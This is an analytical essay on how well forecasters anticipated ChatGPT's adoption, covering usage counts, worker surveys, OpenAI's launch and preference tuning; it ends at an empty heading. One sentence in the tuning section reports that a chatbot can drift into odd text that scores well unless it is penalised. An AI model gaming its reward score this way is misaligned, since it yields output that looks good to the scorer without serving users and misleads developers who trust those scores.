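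The forecast that 70% of white-collar workers would use conversational platforms daily in 2022 was almost certainly too high. In the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, 39.2% of employed Americans had used generative AI for their job in the past week. Even if 60% of workers were white-collar and every one of those users was among them, only about 65% of white-collar workers would have used it weekly, let alone daily. The comparison isn't perfect, because "conversational platforms" also included scripted chatbots and voice assistants, which had little to do with generative AI, but the share in 2022 would reach 70% only under a very loose definition.

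Some of the forecasters who paid most attention to chatbots before 2022 did not underestimate them. A careful reader of this record in autumn 2022 would have learned to discount predictions of a chatbot boom.

Customer service surveys gave similar grounds for doubt. In July 2022, Gartner (2022) predicted that chatbots would be the main customer service channel for roughly a quarter of organisations by 2027. Its survey from early that year had only 50 respondents, but 54% of them already used some kind of chatbot or similar system for customers. When Gartner (2023) surveyed 497 customers, only 8% had used a chatbot in their most recent dealings with customer service, and only a quarter of those said they would use it again. That quarter is about ten people, so it shouldn't carry much weight, but the 8% is low enough to show that customers often didn't use the chatbots organisations offered.

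The survey ran from December 2022 to February 2023, ChatGPT's first three months, when people were ignoring company chatbots but signing up for ChatGPT in enormous numbers. ChatGPT was far better at conversation, but people also encountered it very differently. A company puts a chatbot between customers and the help they want, partly to save on staff, whereas people went to ChatGPT out of curiosity and could ask it anything. Company chatbots were the obvious base rate in 2022, and they would have led a forecaster to expect too little use of ChatGPT.

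In its other big forecast that summer, Gartner (2022) expected conversational AI to cut the cost of call centre staff by $80 billion in 2026, and spending on such systems to reach $1.99 billion in 2022. According to Edge Middle East's *Gartner forecasts conversational AI end-user spending to reach nearly $2 billion*, one in ten of the agents' interactions would be automated by 2026, up from 1.6%. A forecast like this can come true without anyone choosing to use a chatbot, because the company decides whether a chatbot answers the call.

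Generative AI itself appeared in Gartner's forecasts in 2021. In August, Gartner (2021) listed it among emerging technologies for organisations to explore, alongside non-fungible tokens, the digital certificates of ownership that were then fashionable. In October, Gartner (2021) listed it first among its technology trends for 2022 and predicted that it would account for 10% of all data produced by 2025, up from less than 1%. Gartner said it could be used to write software, develop drugs and target marketing, and also for fraud and disinformation.

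The 10% figure is a forecast of generative AI's share of all data produced, which is a poor measure of how many people use it. Text takes up so little space that a billion chatbot replies of 2 kilobytes each come to 2 terabytes, about the same as 400 films of 5 gigabytes. Half the world could start using a chatbot and barely change generative AI's share, while a few companies producing artificial video could change it a lot. There is also no agreed way to measure all the data the world produces, so nobody can really say whether the forecast came true.

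The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, made a broader forecast in September 2018. Its model had about 70% of companies adopting at least one form of AI by 2030, as Netimperative reported. On the American figures for late 2025, the forecast so far looks far too optimistic if one counts firms (about 18%) and nearly right if one counts the people who work for them (about 78%). But it didn't measure how quickly the public would take up a free website, and it doesn't count employees who use ChatGPT without telling their employers.

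It would be unfair to call this a failure of analysis. Gartner's customers are companies, and they wanted to know what to buy.

### Investors in the autumn of 2022

Venture capitalists had more reason to think about the public, because they make money when a product unexpectedly becomes popular. Two months before ChatGPT's launch, Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI* announced that the time for "killer apps" had come. It said they hadn't appeared earlier because the models were hard to run, expensive to use and often closed to outsiders. Sequoia thus recognized that limited access was holding back use, which most forecasters missed, but it expected developers to widen access by building applications on top of the models.

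Sequoia's "Generative AI: A Creative New World", published in September 2022, was much less accurate about what the successful product would look like. It said the best companies would probably focus on specific areas such as code, design or gaming "rather than trying to be everything to everyone", and would first build their tools into software that people already used. It also said that accumulating users would take time. ChatGPT was a separate website for everyone and every subject, and it had a million sign-ups in five days. The essay added that generated images had gone viral because they were much more fun to share than text, which was reasonable at the time, but by December people were sharing text from ChatGPT.

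The essay contains no forecast of users. The closest it comes is an undated claim that generative AI could make billions of knowledge and creative workers at least 10% more efficient or creative. Generative AI assists in 6.3% of American work hours, so each of those hours would have to produce about 2.6 times as much as before for total output to rise by 10%. The required increase is smaller for knowledge workers alone, who presumably use it for more of their time, but measured use is still far below what the claim implies.

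Sequoia was too cautious about what AI would be able to do. Its chart of future progress had AI largely replacing or complementing human work in text, code and images by 2030, according to The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022). A year later the firm admitted that it had expected to wait nearly a decade for code as good as an intern's, Hollywood-quality video and speech that didn't sound mechanical. It said that future had already arrived, though this overstated the quality of video in 2023. It also admitted that it had not foreseen how far demand for chips would exceed supply.

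In the same review, Sequoia Capital credited itself with predicting killer apps, and named ChatGPT first. It listed five mistakes but left out the most interesting one, its advice against being everything to everyone. It came closest to acknowledging this when it noted that the most successful products so far had come from companies that built both the model and the application.

On 16 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published *Art Isn’t Dead, It’s Just Machine-Generated* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022). The article argued that AI would replace artists long before it replaced programmers, because difficult creative work seemed easier to automate than fairly simple programming. This was a forecast about the order in which abilities would arrive. At the time, people still associated generative AI mainly with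 pictures.

### Would anyone notice?

Forecasts of public attention were rarer still, and most of them came from people who were worried about AI or irritated by the hype.

In October 2017 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, meaning no event that would let people say such AI was close without fear of looking foolish. He compared this to a psychology experiment in which people in a room filling with smoke mostly stayed put as long as the others did.

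ChatGPT came closer to an alarm than Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. By Sequoia's account, debates about regulation and "looming superintelligence" had consumed Washington within a year. But Yudkowsky was talking about general agreement that human-level AI was near, and millions of people can try a chatbot without agreeing on that. His argument gave a reason to expect public silence on that one question and included no date or number, so it would be a stretch to count it as a wrong forecast of ChatGPT's popularity.

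In February 2018, Alexander predicted that the next five years would bring spectacular achievements in AI, along with a general refusal to believe that they meant anything broader. If AI learned to produce pictures and stories on request, he expected people to say that this was nothing like real art. He was roughly right for most of that period, and developers used GPT-3 for more than two years without much of the public noticing. The five years ended less than three months after ChatGPT's launch, by which time the public had at least stopped being indifferent.

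The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a persistent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2024 he decided that it had emerged in 2023, in the form of ChatGPT and similar systems. His timing was good, but these systems are themselves a product of deep learning, so a stricter judge could say that the prediction hasn't come true yet. Brooks was also predicting only what people would agree was important, not how many of them would use it.

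### The forecasts side by side

The forecasts that people still remember are a selected sample. *Asterisk* interviewed Kokotajlo about a five-year-old blog post because so much of it had come true. Readers at the time replied with their own forecasts, and one expected the best models to solve only about 40% of the problems in the MATH test in 2024, a level that AI had already passed by June 2022. Wrong forecasts like that one are unlikely to get the same attention. Gartner's press releases are less selected in this respect, because the company publishes dozens of them and leaves the wrong ones online, but anyone looking them up now still chooses among them with hindsight. The table shows the kinds of mistakes people made, but not how common each kind was among everyone who thought about AI before 2022.

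| Source | Date | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | January 2018 | Arrival of an agreed "next big thing" in AI | 2023 to 2027 | 2023, by his own grading | None, if language models count |
| Alexander | February 2018 | Public reaction to advances in AI | No wider significance seen in them by 2023 | Largely held until ChatGPT | Attention, too low at the very end |
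| McKinsey, in Netimperative | September 2018 | Companies using at least one form of AI | About 70% by 2030 | Open; about 18% of American firms in late 2025 | Too early to say |
| Goasduff, for Gartner | July 2019 | White-collar workers using conversational platforms daily | 70% by 2022 | No exact count, but almost certainly far lower | Diffusion, too high |
| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | Hype in 2023 | "Insane" | Much as described | None |
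| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | Growth in chatbot users in 2024 | Slowing, with most users already captured | ChatGPT went on to about 700 million weekly users by July 2025 | Diffusion, too low, partly because of a capability error |
| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | Regular chatbot users in 2026 | Hundreds of millions | Probably somewhat more than a billion | Diffusion, slightly too low |
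| Gartner | October 2021 | Generative AI's share of all data produced | 10% by 2025 | No agreed measure | Impossible to score |
| Gartner | July 2022 | Organisations with chatbots as their main customer service channel | About 25% by 2027 | Open; 8% of customers used one in their latest contact in early 2023 | Too early to say |
| Sequoia Capital | September 2022 | Type of product that would succeed | Specialised tools, often inside existing software | A free, general chatbot on its own website | Diffusion, through packaging |
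| Sequoia Capital, recalling its 2022 view | September 2023 | Time until AI could code like an intern and speak like a human | Nearly ten years | About one year, by its own account | Capability, too slow |

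## How many people used it, and how much: surveys and usage counts

OpenAI's counts of accounts and browsers are the main evidence for how many people use ChatGPT. Most of the evidence on how much people use generative AI comes from surveys of American workers, who estimate their own use from memory.

### The first two months

The million people of the first five days were registrations, and Chatterji and colleagues, who had access to OpenAI's records, give the same figure.

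At the start of February 2023, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly active users in January. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reports that they used data from Similarweb, a firm that analyses web traffic. The data showed an average of about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level. UBS put the figure for ChatGPT's first month at 57 million, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January*.

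This estimate is less precise than its fame suggests. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, gives 123 million from a UBS research note, and calls them "unique visitors" in one place and "active users" in another, though one person who opens the site on a phone and a laptop can count as two visitors. But the order of magnitude is believable. Thirteen million visitors a day for 31 days makes about 400 million daily visitors in total, so each person came on about four days that month if there were 100 million of them, or a little over three if there were 123 million.

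OpenAI later reported weekly users. The January data imply a weekly total between 13 million, if the same people came every day, and 91 million, if nobody came on more than one day. Chatterji and colleagues counted more than 100 million logged-in weekly users a year after ChatGPT's launch, so weekly use grew over the rest of 2023, by as little as about 10% or as much as almost eightfold. The earliest users were less active at the end of that year than at the start, so Sequoia Capital's impression in September 2023 that demand was levelling off had some basis.

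### From 100 million to 1.2 billion

After 2023 the numbers come from OpenAI, which announces a new total every few months. Growth was rapid in mid-2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reported a rise from 500 million weekly users to about 700 million in four months, according to Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users*. Growth then slowed, with The Keyword reporting 100 million more users between October 2025 and February 2026. eWeek was already anticipating a billion weekly users that February in *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026).

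OpenAI announced a billion "active users" on 31 July 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that the company had hoped to get there about seven months earlier. On 29 September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) mentioned "our collective 1.2B weekly users".

| Date | Weekly users | Average monthly increase since the previous row | Source |
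|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Over 100 million | | Chatterji and colleagues |
| November 2024 | Almost 350 million | About 20 million | Chatterji and colleagues |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | About 40 million | Maginative |
| End of July 2025 | 700 million | About 50 million | Chatterji and colleagues |
| October 2025 | 800 million | About 40 million | The Keyword |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | About 20 million | eWeek |
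| End of July 2026 | Over 1 billion, not described as weekly | About 20 million | AFP |
| End of September 2026 | 1.2 billion | About 100 million | OpenAI |

OpenAI itself announced more than 300 million weekly users in December 2024, which fits the second row. The monthly increases are approximate because the company announces round numbers as it passes them.

Even so, the last increase is odd, because ChatGPT had been adding about 20 million users a month since the autumn of 2025 and then apparently added five times as many. In early November, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted an interview in which an OpenAI executive, Adam Fry, described the same jump: "from one billion to 1.2 in just the last two months". Part of the jump may come from a change in who was counted, since the July figure covered all of OpenAI's products, including its programming tool Codex,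 and the September figure was for "collective" users. New products may also have brought in many people. In early December, OpenAI still put the total at just over 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story.

According to the same summary, over 100 million users pay, up from about 59 million consumer and business subscribers in February. Only about one weekly user in twelve pays, but paying users are much stronger evidence of lasting use, because few people pay for an account they have forgotten.

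### Accounts, browsers and people

OpenAI counts accounts and browsers, not people. For users who log in, it counts distinct email addresses, so someone with a work account and a private one counts twice. Since April 2024, people have also been able to use ChatGPT without logging in, and OpenAI tells these users apart by cookies, the small files that a website stores in a browser. A person who uses a phone and a laptop without logging in on either therefore counts as two users, and clearing the cookies midweek can add a third. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, for these reasons, their counts probably exceed the number of people.

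That also makes growth between 2024 and 2025 harder to measure. The figures for the first two anniversaries cover only logged-in users, while the 700 million for July 2025 includes everyone. Part of the apparent doubling in eight months therefore comes from the change in definition, though logged-out users were a minority. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that social media posts drew new attention to the footnote in December 2026, and that it is unclear when OpenAI began including logged-out visitors in its public totals.

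If more than one in six of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, ChatGPT would have fewer than a billion users, and Kokotajlo's "hundreds of millions" for 2026 would be right for ChatGPT alone. Double counting on that scale wouldn't change the general picture, but the possibility is a reason not to grade a forecast as wrong for being 20% too low.

ChatGPT's user count can also understate adoption, because it leaves out people who use only rival products. In the American survey by Bick and colleagues in late 2024, 28% of respondents used ChatGPT and 39% used some generative AI product, so at least a quarter of users didn't use ChatGPT. According to data from the analytics firm Apptopia, reported by Fortune (2026), ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. OpenAI's count of ChatGPT users more than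 doubled over roughly the same period, so the total number of chatbot users probably grew even faster.

### Asking people instead

A survey avoids the duplicates because each person answers once. The Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick, Blandin and Deming use, has run since 2020 and has asked about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. About 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 answer each time. They come from an online panel of about 15 million people run by the survey company Qualtrics. Each completed survey costs $5.50, and the respondent gets 30% to 50% of that.

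The panel isn't a random sample of the population, so the researchers correct for its make-up. Qualtrics first targets its invitations by age, sex, education, income and other characteristics. It drops people who finish in under half the typical time or who won't promise to give their best answers. The researchers then weight the remaining responses. People with no more than a high-school education, for example, made up 32.9% of the 2024 sample but 37.1% of the population, so each of their answers counts for about 13% more. Correcting for education slightly disturbs the balance by age or employment, so an algorithm repeatedly adjusts for each in turn until all of them match the government's monthly labour survey.

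Bick and colleagues based their wording on a question the government asked in 1984, "Do you [directly] use a computer for your job?", so that they could compare the spread of AI with that of computers and the internet. Employed people answer one question about using AI for their job and another about using it outside work. Anyone who says yes to either counts as a user in the overall figure.

Even after weighting, people who answer online surveys for a couple of dollars may be keener on new software than others of the same age and education. To check for this, the researchers compared their results on earnings and industries, for which they hadn't set quotas, with official figures and found them close. They also put the AI questions to a different online panel in December 2024 and got very similar answers. The best check is that their figure for ChatGPT use is close to that of a survey that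 picked addresses at random and included people without internet access.

| Survey date | Adults 18–64 using generative AI | Employed adults using it for work |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| February 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| May 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
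| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

With 5,000 respondents, chance can move a figure near 50% by about 1.4 percentage points either way, and weighting makes the uncertainty somewhat larger, so a single quarter's change means little. The 17-point rise in the overall rate is far too large to be chance. In Bick and colleagues' series, use for work was no higher in February 2025 than in August 2024, but it rose by more than 12 points over the next five quarters. Neither rate shows signs of levelling off.

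The researchers later raised the survey's overall usage rate for 2024. The working paper gave 39% for August and November 2024, while Bick and colleagues' published version gives 45% for late 2024, in line with the current series. The current series also has a higher figure for the August survey itself, so the difference can't be growth in use. It must come from how the researchers processed the answers, such as whom they kept in the sample or how they weighted them. The published abstract gives no reason. Casual users don't account for all of the change, because the share of workers who had used generative AI for their job in the past week was also revised, from 23% to 27%. Comparing the old 39% with the latest 62% would show a rise of 23 points and overstate the growth by about a third.

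### Firms, hours and tasks

The Census Bureau's survey of firms gives much lower figures. Bick and colleagues report that the adoption rate rose from 3.7% in December 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. By the autumn of 2025, just before the bureau changed the survey's wording, it had reached about 10%, nearly triple the December 2023 rate.

The gap exists partly because there are so many tiny firms, and partly because employees often start using a tool without asking their employer. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, recalls that office workers in the early 2010s signed up for Box through their web browsers because they disliked their employers' software, sometimes years before the IT department was involved. A manager filling in a government form may not know about such use, or may not count it as the firm's.

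Even where a firm has adopted AI, few of its employees may use it. In a May 2026 survey of businesses in the region around St. Louis, 34% said a small share of employees used AI regularly, 25% were only testing it and 11% didn't use it, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* (2026). At most 30% therefore had wider use. Among those with little or no use, 38% cited a lack of skills, data or technical infrastructure, and 34% thought the tools weren't yet useful for their business.

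The share of working time spent using generative AI is smaller still. In the published version of their study, Bick and colleagues estimate it at between 1% and 7% of all work hours in late 2024, with a midpoint of 4%. By the second quarter of 2026, the estimate was 6.3%, and the share of workers using generative AI for their job had risen from about 32% to 45%. Dividing the share of hours by the share of workers gives a rough estimate of how much of their working time users spent with AI, about 12% in late 2024 and 14% in 2026. The 2024 range is so wide that there could have been no change. Most of the growth in assisted hours came from more workers using AI rather than from heavier use by each worker.

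For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed almost 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, from an official American list, and asked which the worker performed and which of those the worker regularly did with generative AI. They call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but in only one out of six do more than 70% use it. The highest rate for any task is 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the study, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

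"Shallow" here means that many people who do a task don't use AI for it. It doesn't describe how long the others use AI, so this finding is separate from the low share of hours, though consistent with it.

The study also tested how well a forecaster could have predicted adoption from AI's abilities alone. Several research groups have scored occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Depending on the score used, these predictions explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations. The predicted rate for medical secretaries was 61%, but only 16.8% use AI, perhaps because they handle private records. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it at roughly double the predicted rate. Within an occupation, AI's ability to do the work is much the same for everyone, yet some people use it and others don't, and even a perfect forecast of what AI could do would have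 left most of that variation unexplained.

### Does quick trial mean quick diffusion?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people have read too much into the headline rates. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI changes the economy only after developers have turned new methods into useful products and organisations have changed how they work, and that this last stage is slow however quickly the methods improve. Anyone can try a chatbot in a minute for free, but a hospital can take years to redesign its records, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. They point out that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that the first published estimate put this use at only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They also object to the comparison with personal computers, since buying a computer was a much bigger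 commitment than opening a free website.

The later figures mostly support them on workplace use. Almost two years later, only a minority use generative AI for any given task in most cases, and hours per user have barely changed.

Early users didn't drift away, which is the best evidence that they were doing more than trying the technology. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up. The first group sent fewer messages during 2023, but its use began to grow again in late 2024 and by 2025 was higher than ever. These totals cover the whole group, including people who quit. The researchers credit better models and users' gradual discovery of new things to do with them. Bick and colleagues find a similar pattern in the workplace, where people with at least six months' experience use generative AI for more of their tasks. This may be because enthusiasts started earlier, but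 the study also found that outside pressures to use AI at work predict use at home, which fits the idea that people learn to use it in one place and then use it in the other. If so, use should deepen as more people gain experience.

OpenAI's message counts help reconcile the two sides. Consumers sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later. ChatGPT had roughly 200 million weekly users in the summer of 2024 and 700 million in the summer of 2025, so the average user went from about 16 messages a week to about 26. The increase came entirely from non-work messages, which rose from about eight per user per week to 19, while work messages stayed at about seven. These figures are rough because the user and message counts come from slightly different dates, and they exclude business accounts and programming tools, where work use may have grown. Still, they are consistent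 with the survey of hours.

Estimates of the share of messages about work also vary. It was 27% in June 2025, but *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) cites a newer global figure of 37.3% from OpenAI. The share may have risen since, or OpenAI may have sampled or classified the messages differently. In the Australian study's own data, from people who agreed to share their chatbot conversations, the share was 61.1%.

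Hours of use may also be the wrong measure for a tool meant to save time. If a chatbot drafts in one minute a letter that used to take an hour, the survey records one minute of use. But workers in the same survey also estimated how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI, and their answers averaged 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024. If AI assisted 4% of hours, the midpoint of the range, that is about 20 minutes saved for every hour of use. Workers may misjudge what they save, but by their own estimates AI did not have an enormous effect that the low share of hours failed to show.

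Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a count of users can't show how fast AI is changing the economy. But a billion weekly users is significant in itself, and hours of AI-assisted office work would have been the wrong thing to predict for someone in 2021 trying to forecast the public's use of chatbots.

### Which measure forecasters missed

Forecasters most clearly missed how soon people would start using generative AI. Even on a cautious reading of the traffic data, tens of millions of people had used ChatGPT by the end of January 2023. The earlier surveys, tournaments and scenarios gave no figure for that period. Kokotajlo's longer-run forecast, for 2026, was fairly close.

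Forecasts of use at work were too high rather than too low. Gartner's forecast of daily use by most white-collar workers in 2022 was still far too high in late 2024, when 10% of employed Americans used generative AI every workday, according to Bick and colleagues. Hardly anyone forecast the share of working hours, so there is nothing to score, but the 10% gain that Sequoia hoped for is far above the 1.4% of hours that Americans said they were saving.

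## The launch of ChatGPT and the products that did not take off

OpenAI's employees expected far too few users for ChatGPT, even though some of them had been working on the chatbot for most of a year by November 2022. They already knew what it could do, so their mistake was about how people would react to it. Outside forecasters had to predict both the reaction and what chatbots would be able to do.

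### What OpenAI's staff expected

Some OpenAI employees started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2023) quotes. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* describes a company Slack poll in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. When somebody suggested a million, colleagues called that wildly optimistic. The journalist Karen Hao reports that OpenAI provisioned its servers for 100,000 users.

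These accounts are mostly consistent. If most people guessed 10,000 to 50,000, a top bet of 100,000 is unsurprising, and cautious engineers might well have prepared for that number. The accounts conflict only over the figure of one million, which may have been a remark rather than a bet, or there may have been two polls. *The Atlantic* relied on one employee, and The Verge's interviewees were looking back after two years, so details could easily have been misremembered.

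ChatGPT had a million sign-ups in five days, ten times the highest bet and 20 to 100 times the typical guess. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in January 2023 that he would have expected "maybe one order of magnitude less of everything". That would match the highest bet, but Altman said it after he knew the result.

OpenAI's actions before the launch suggest that it did not seriously expect a million users, and they are better evidence than what people remember thinking. Until the night before the launch, the product's name was "Chat with GPT-3.5". In Rachitsky's podcast transcript *Nick Turley*, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, says the team released it just before a holiday and planned to come back, look at the data and wind it down. Greg Brockman says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra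 and Alignment* that OpenAI's researchers had faster code for running the model, but nobody had moved it into the public version. Users in Japan crashed the site within hours.

The employees had reasons for their low guesses. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year to almost no interest. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, recalls in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that so many general-purpose chatbots had come before that he "knew the odds were stacked against us." He was forecasting from a base rate, which is where forecasters are usually advised to start.

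The people who tried ChatGPT before its release gave no clear warning either. The Verge reports that the team shared a prototype with about 50 friends and relatives, and that Fedus remembers about 10% of them using it every day. John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led the research behind it, told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and relatives tested it, and that "they basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". Brockman remembers about 200 testers, whom the company had to pay, but he may be thinking of a separate group.

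Ten per cent of 50 testers is five people, and even if they had been a random sample of the public, the result would have been compatible with a true rate of daily use from about 3% to 22%. Nor is 10% remarkable compared with the 14% that Sequoia Capital later found for the median generative AI app. Two of the testers, both company founders, used the chatbot for 12 to 16 hours a day, which might have made the team think harder. But OpenAI could at best learn from a private test how many people would keep using ChatGPT after trying it, not how many would hear of it.

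OpenAI's best clue that people wanted a general chatbot came from narrower prototypes it didn't release, including a bot that joined meetings and a coding tool. Turley says that whenever the team tested one of these, people wanted to use it for everything else, which was evidence against Sequoia Capital's advice to specialise. Brockman's account is less encouraging. He says the company turned to expert chatbots because testers hadn't taken to the general one, but it lacked the data to train them and then released ChatGPT almost as a "Hail Mary". Both accounts can be true, since people may want a general tool and still not know what to do with it when they first see an empty text box.

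### Why familiarity misled them

In early 2023, Heaven asked Jan Leike, who led the team responsible for making OpenAI's models do what users want, why ChatGPT had spread so fast. Leike said, "Like, honestly, we don't understand." His colleague Sandhini Agarwal suggested that people who work on the models all the time "forget how surprising they can be" to everyone else.

The employees were comparing ChatGPT with OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, which was better. It had finished training in August 2022, and they had been using it for about three months. Brockman now calls his low opinion of GPT-3.5 "my prediction error". He says that whenever there is a new model, people at OpenAI see only the flaws in the previous one. Hardly anybody outside the company had seen GPT-4. For most newcomers, the natural comparison was with a bank's customer service bot, and ChatGPT was far better than that.

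The employees had also seen the systems improve in small steps and knew their failures, whereas the public saw several years of progress at once. Altman told an audience in January 2023 that these systems are "impressive but not robust": the first demonstration is astonishing, but the weaknesses show after a hundred uses. Someone with that much experience may be a good judge of whether people will still want a chatbot in a year, but first-week sign-ups depend on the first use or on a friend's screenshot.

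Another reason, though none of the builders states it explicitly, is probably that OpenAI's researchers already knew how to get a good answer out of GPT-3 by writing a careful prompt with examples. A chatbot that needed no such prompt saved them a little effort, but it let everyone else get answers they otherwise could not.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the testers, who weren't employees, weren't enthusiastic either. According to Brockman, they were unsure what they were supposed to talk about. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues at Meta (2023) describe the same difficulty with their own chatbot in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*. They argue that people open a research chatbot with no purpose and no idea what it can do, so they have to work out what kind of conversation is possible while holding one.

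Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT after the launch, and he thinks people learned what to do with it by seeing what others had done. The screenshots also advertised the product. A few dozen private testers couldn't produce this effect, so the test left out one of the main things that made ChatGPT take off.

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, and the team was "in awe" of it, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided not to release it. In February 2026, Amodei said that the company had feared starting an arms race, NDTV reports. So one group that knew a similar system well did expect a strong reaction. Anthropic may have expected more than OpenAI did because Claude was its best model, while ChatGPT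 ran on OpenAI's second best. But Amodei was worried about how other laboratories would react, and that is not a prediction of how many people would sign up. Both accounts also date from after ChatGPT had become famous.

### What training on preferences changed for the user

If someone asks how to fix a dripping tap, a model that only predicts text may well add three more questions about plumbing, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI first tried to fix this by training models to follow instructions, and these did answer the question. But Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the task, completing text in a nice or helpful way, was badly defined. It was unclear what the model should do and how people should rate its replies. Chat was easier to rate because people already had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave. Their ratings were more consistent,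 which gave the model a more coherent personality.

In the standard version of the method, the scores that the second model gives to replies are meant to satisfy

**chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

If A and B have equal scores, the chance is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is about 73%, and with a three-point lead it is about 95%. Developers fit the scores to thousands of real comparisons. When they adjust the chatbot, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise it can start producing odd text that happens to score well.

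According to Leike, OpenAI wanted the chatbot, among other things, to ask a follow-up question when a request is unclear, say that it is an AI, refuse certain tasks and not claim abilities it lacks. The raters also introduced some habits that nobody had planned. Nobody wrote in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which became a running joke among users, but the raters liked replies that contained it.

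The biggest change for newcomers was probably that a bad first request no longer mattered much. Someone who asked for a wedding speech and got one that was too long could say so and get a shorter one. With the older models, they would have had to work out what was wrong with the prompt and start again.

### Ability or packaging?

Schulman says that on standard benchmarks the models "don't actually differ substantially", and that ChatGPT was just more accessible and usable. Leike agrees that it wasn't fundamentally more capable than what OpenAI already had, and says the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Turley says they had been available for six months or more, and thinks anyone could have built a similar product that would have taken off, though perhaps with a slightly weaker model. Schulman told Patel that a chat page on top of OpenAI's earlier instruction-following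 model would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT.

All of this, along with the training method itself, suggests that the tuning mostly changed how the model presented abilities it already had. The ratings contain very little information about history or chemistry, and the penalty for straying from the original model keeps the chatbot close to it. The training mostly works by greatly raising the probability of good replies that the model could already have given.

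But making a useful reply much more likely can matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an untuned model gives a useful reply to a plainly worded question 5% of the time, and tuning raises that to 90%. A researcher who tries the untuned model 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one useful reply, and might fairly conclude that the ability is there. A newcomer who tries it once will nearly always be disappointed. Tuning would therefore seem like a modest improvement to the researcher, even though it made the model work for the newcomer.

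Benchmark results tend to reflect the researcher's experience of a model, because whoever runs the tests takes care to put the questions in a form the model can handle. They would therefore miss much of what the tuning did for an ordinary user. Schulman also says that the earlier instruction-following model was good at poetry but worse at sticking to facts and knowing its own limits, a difference that is hard to call packaging. During development, he realised that fairly simple methods could reduce the tendency to make things up.

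By 2024, GPT-4's Elo score, a rating based on which of two replies people prefer, had risen by about 100 points since its release. With a lead that size, people would choose the newer version about 64% of the time. Schulman attributes most of the gain to training that came after the main text-prediction stage. Some of it may come from tone, since people can prefer a reply that is no more correct, but packaging probably doesn't explain all of this gain either.

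Turley rejects the distinction between model and product, saying "the model is the product". Still, he attributes roughly a third of the later improvement in retention to making the model better at what people used it for and giving it a more pleasant manner. He attributes another third to new features that needed research, such as web search and memory, and the rest to ordinary product work, such as letting people use ChatGPT without logging in. These are guesses about later years, so they can't be applied to the launch, but they make it doubtful that either ability or packaging alone explains ChatGPT's popularity.

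Whether the tuning counts as added ability or as packaging depends on what the forecaster was trying to predict. The tuning did little to raise test scores, but it added a lot to what an untrained person could get done in ten minutes. Forecasters before 2022 almost always predicted something closer to test scores, which is a good reason to treat the tuning as packaging. The classification makes no difference for OpenAI's staff, because they had access to the tuned model.

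### Similar products, different results

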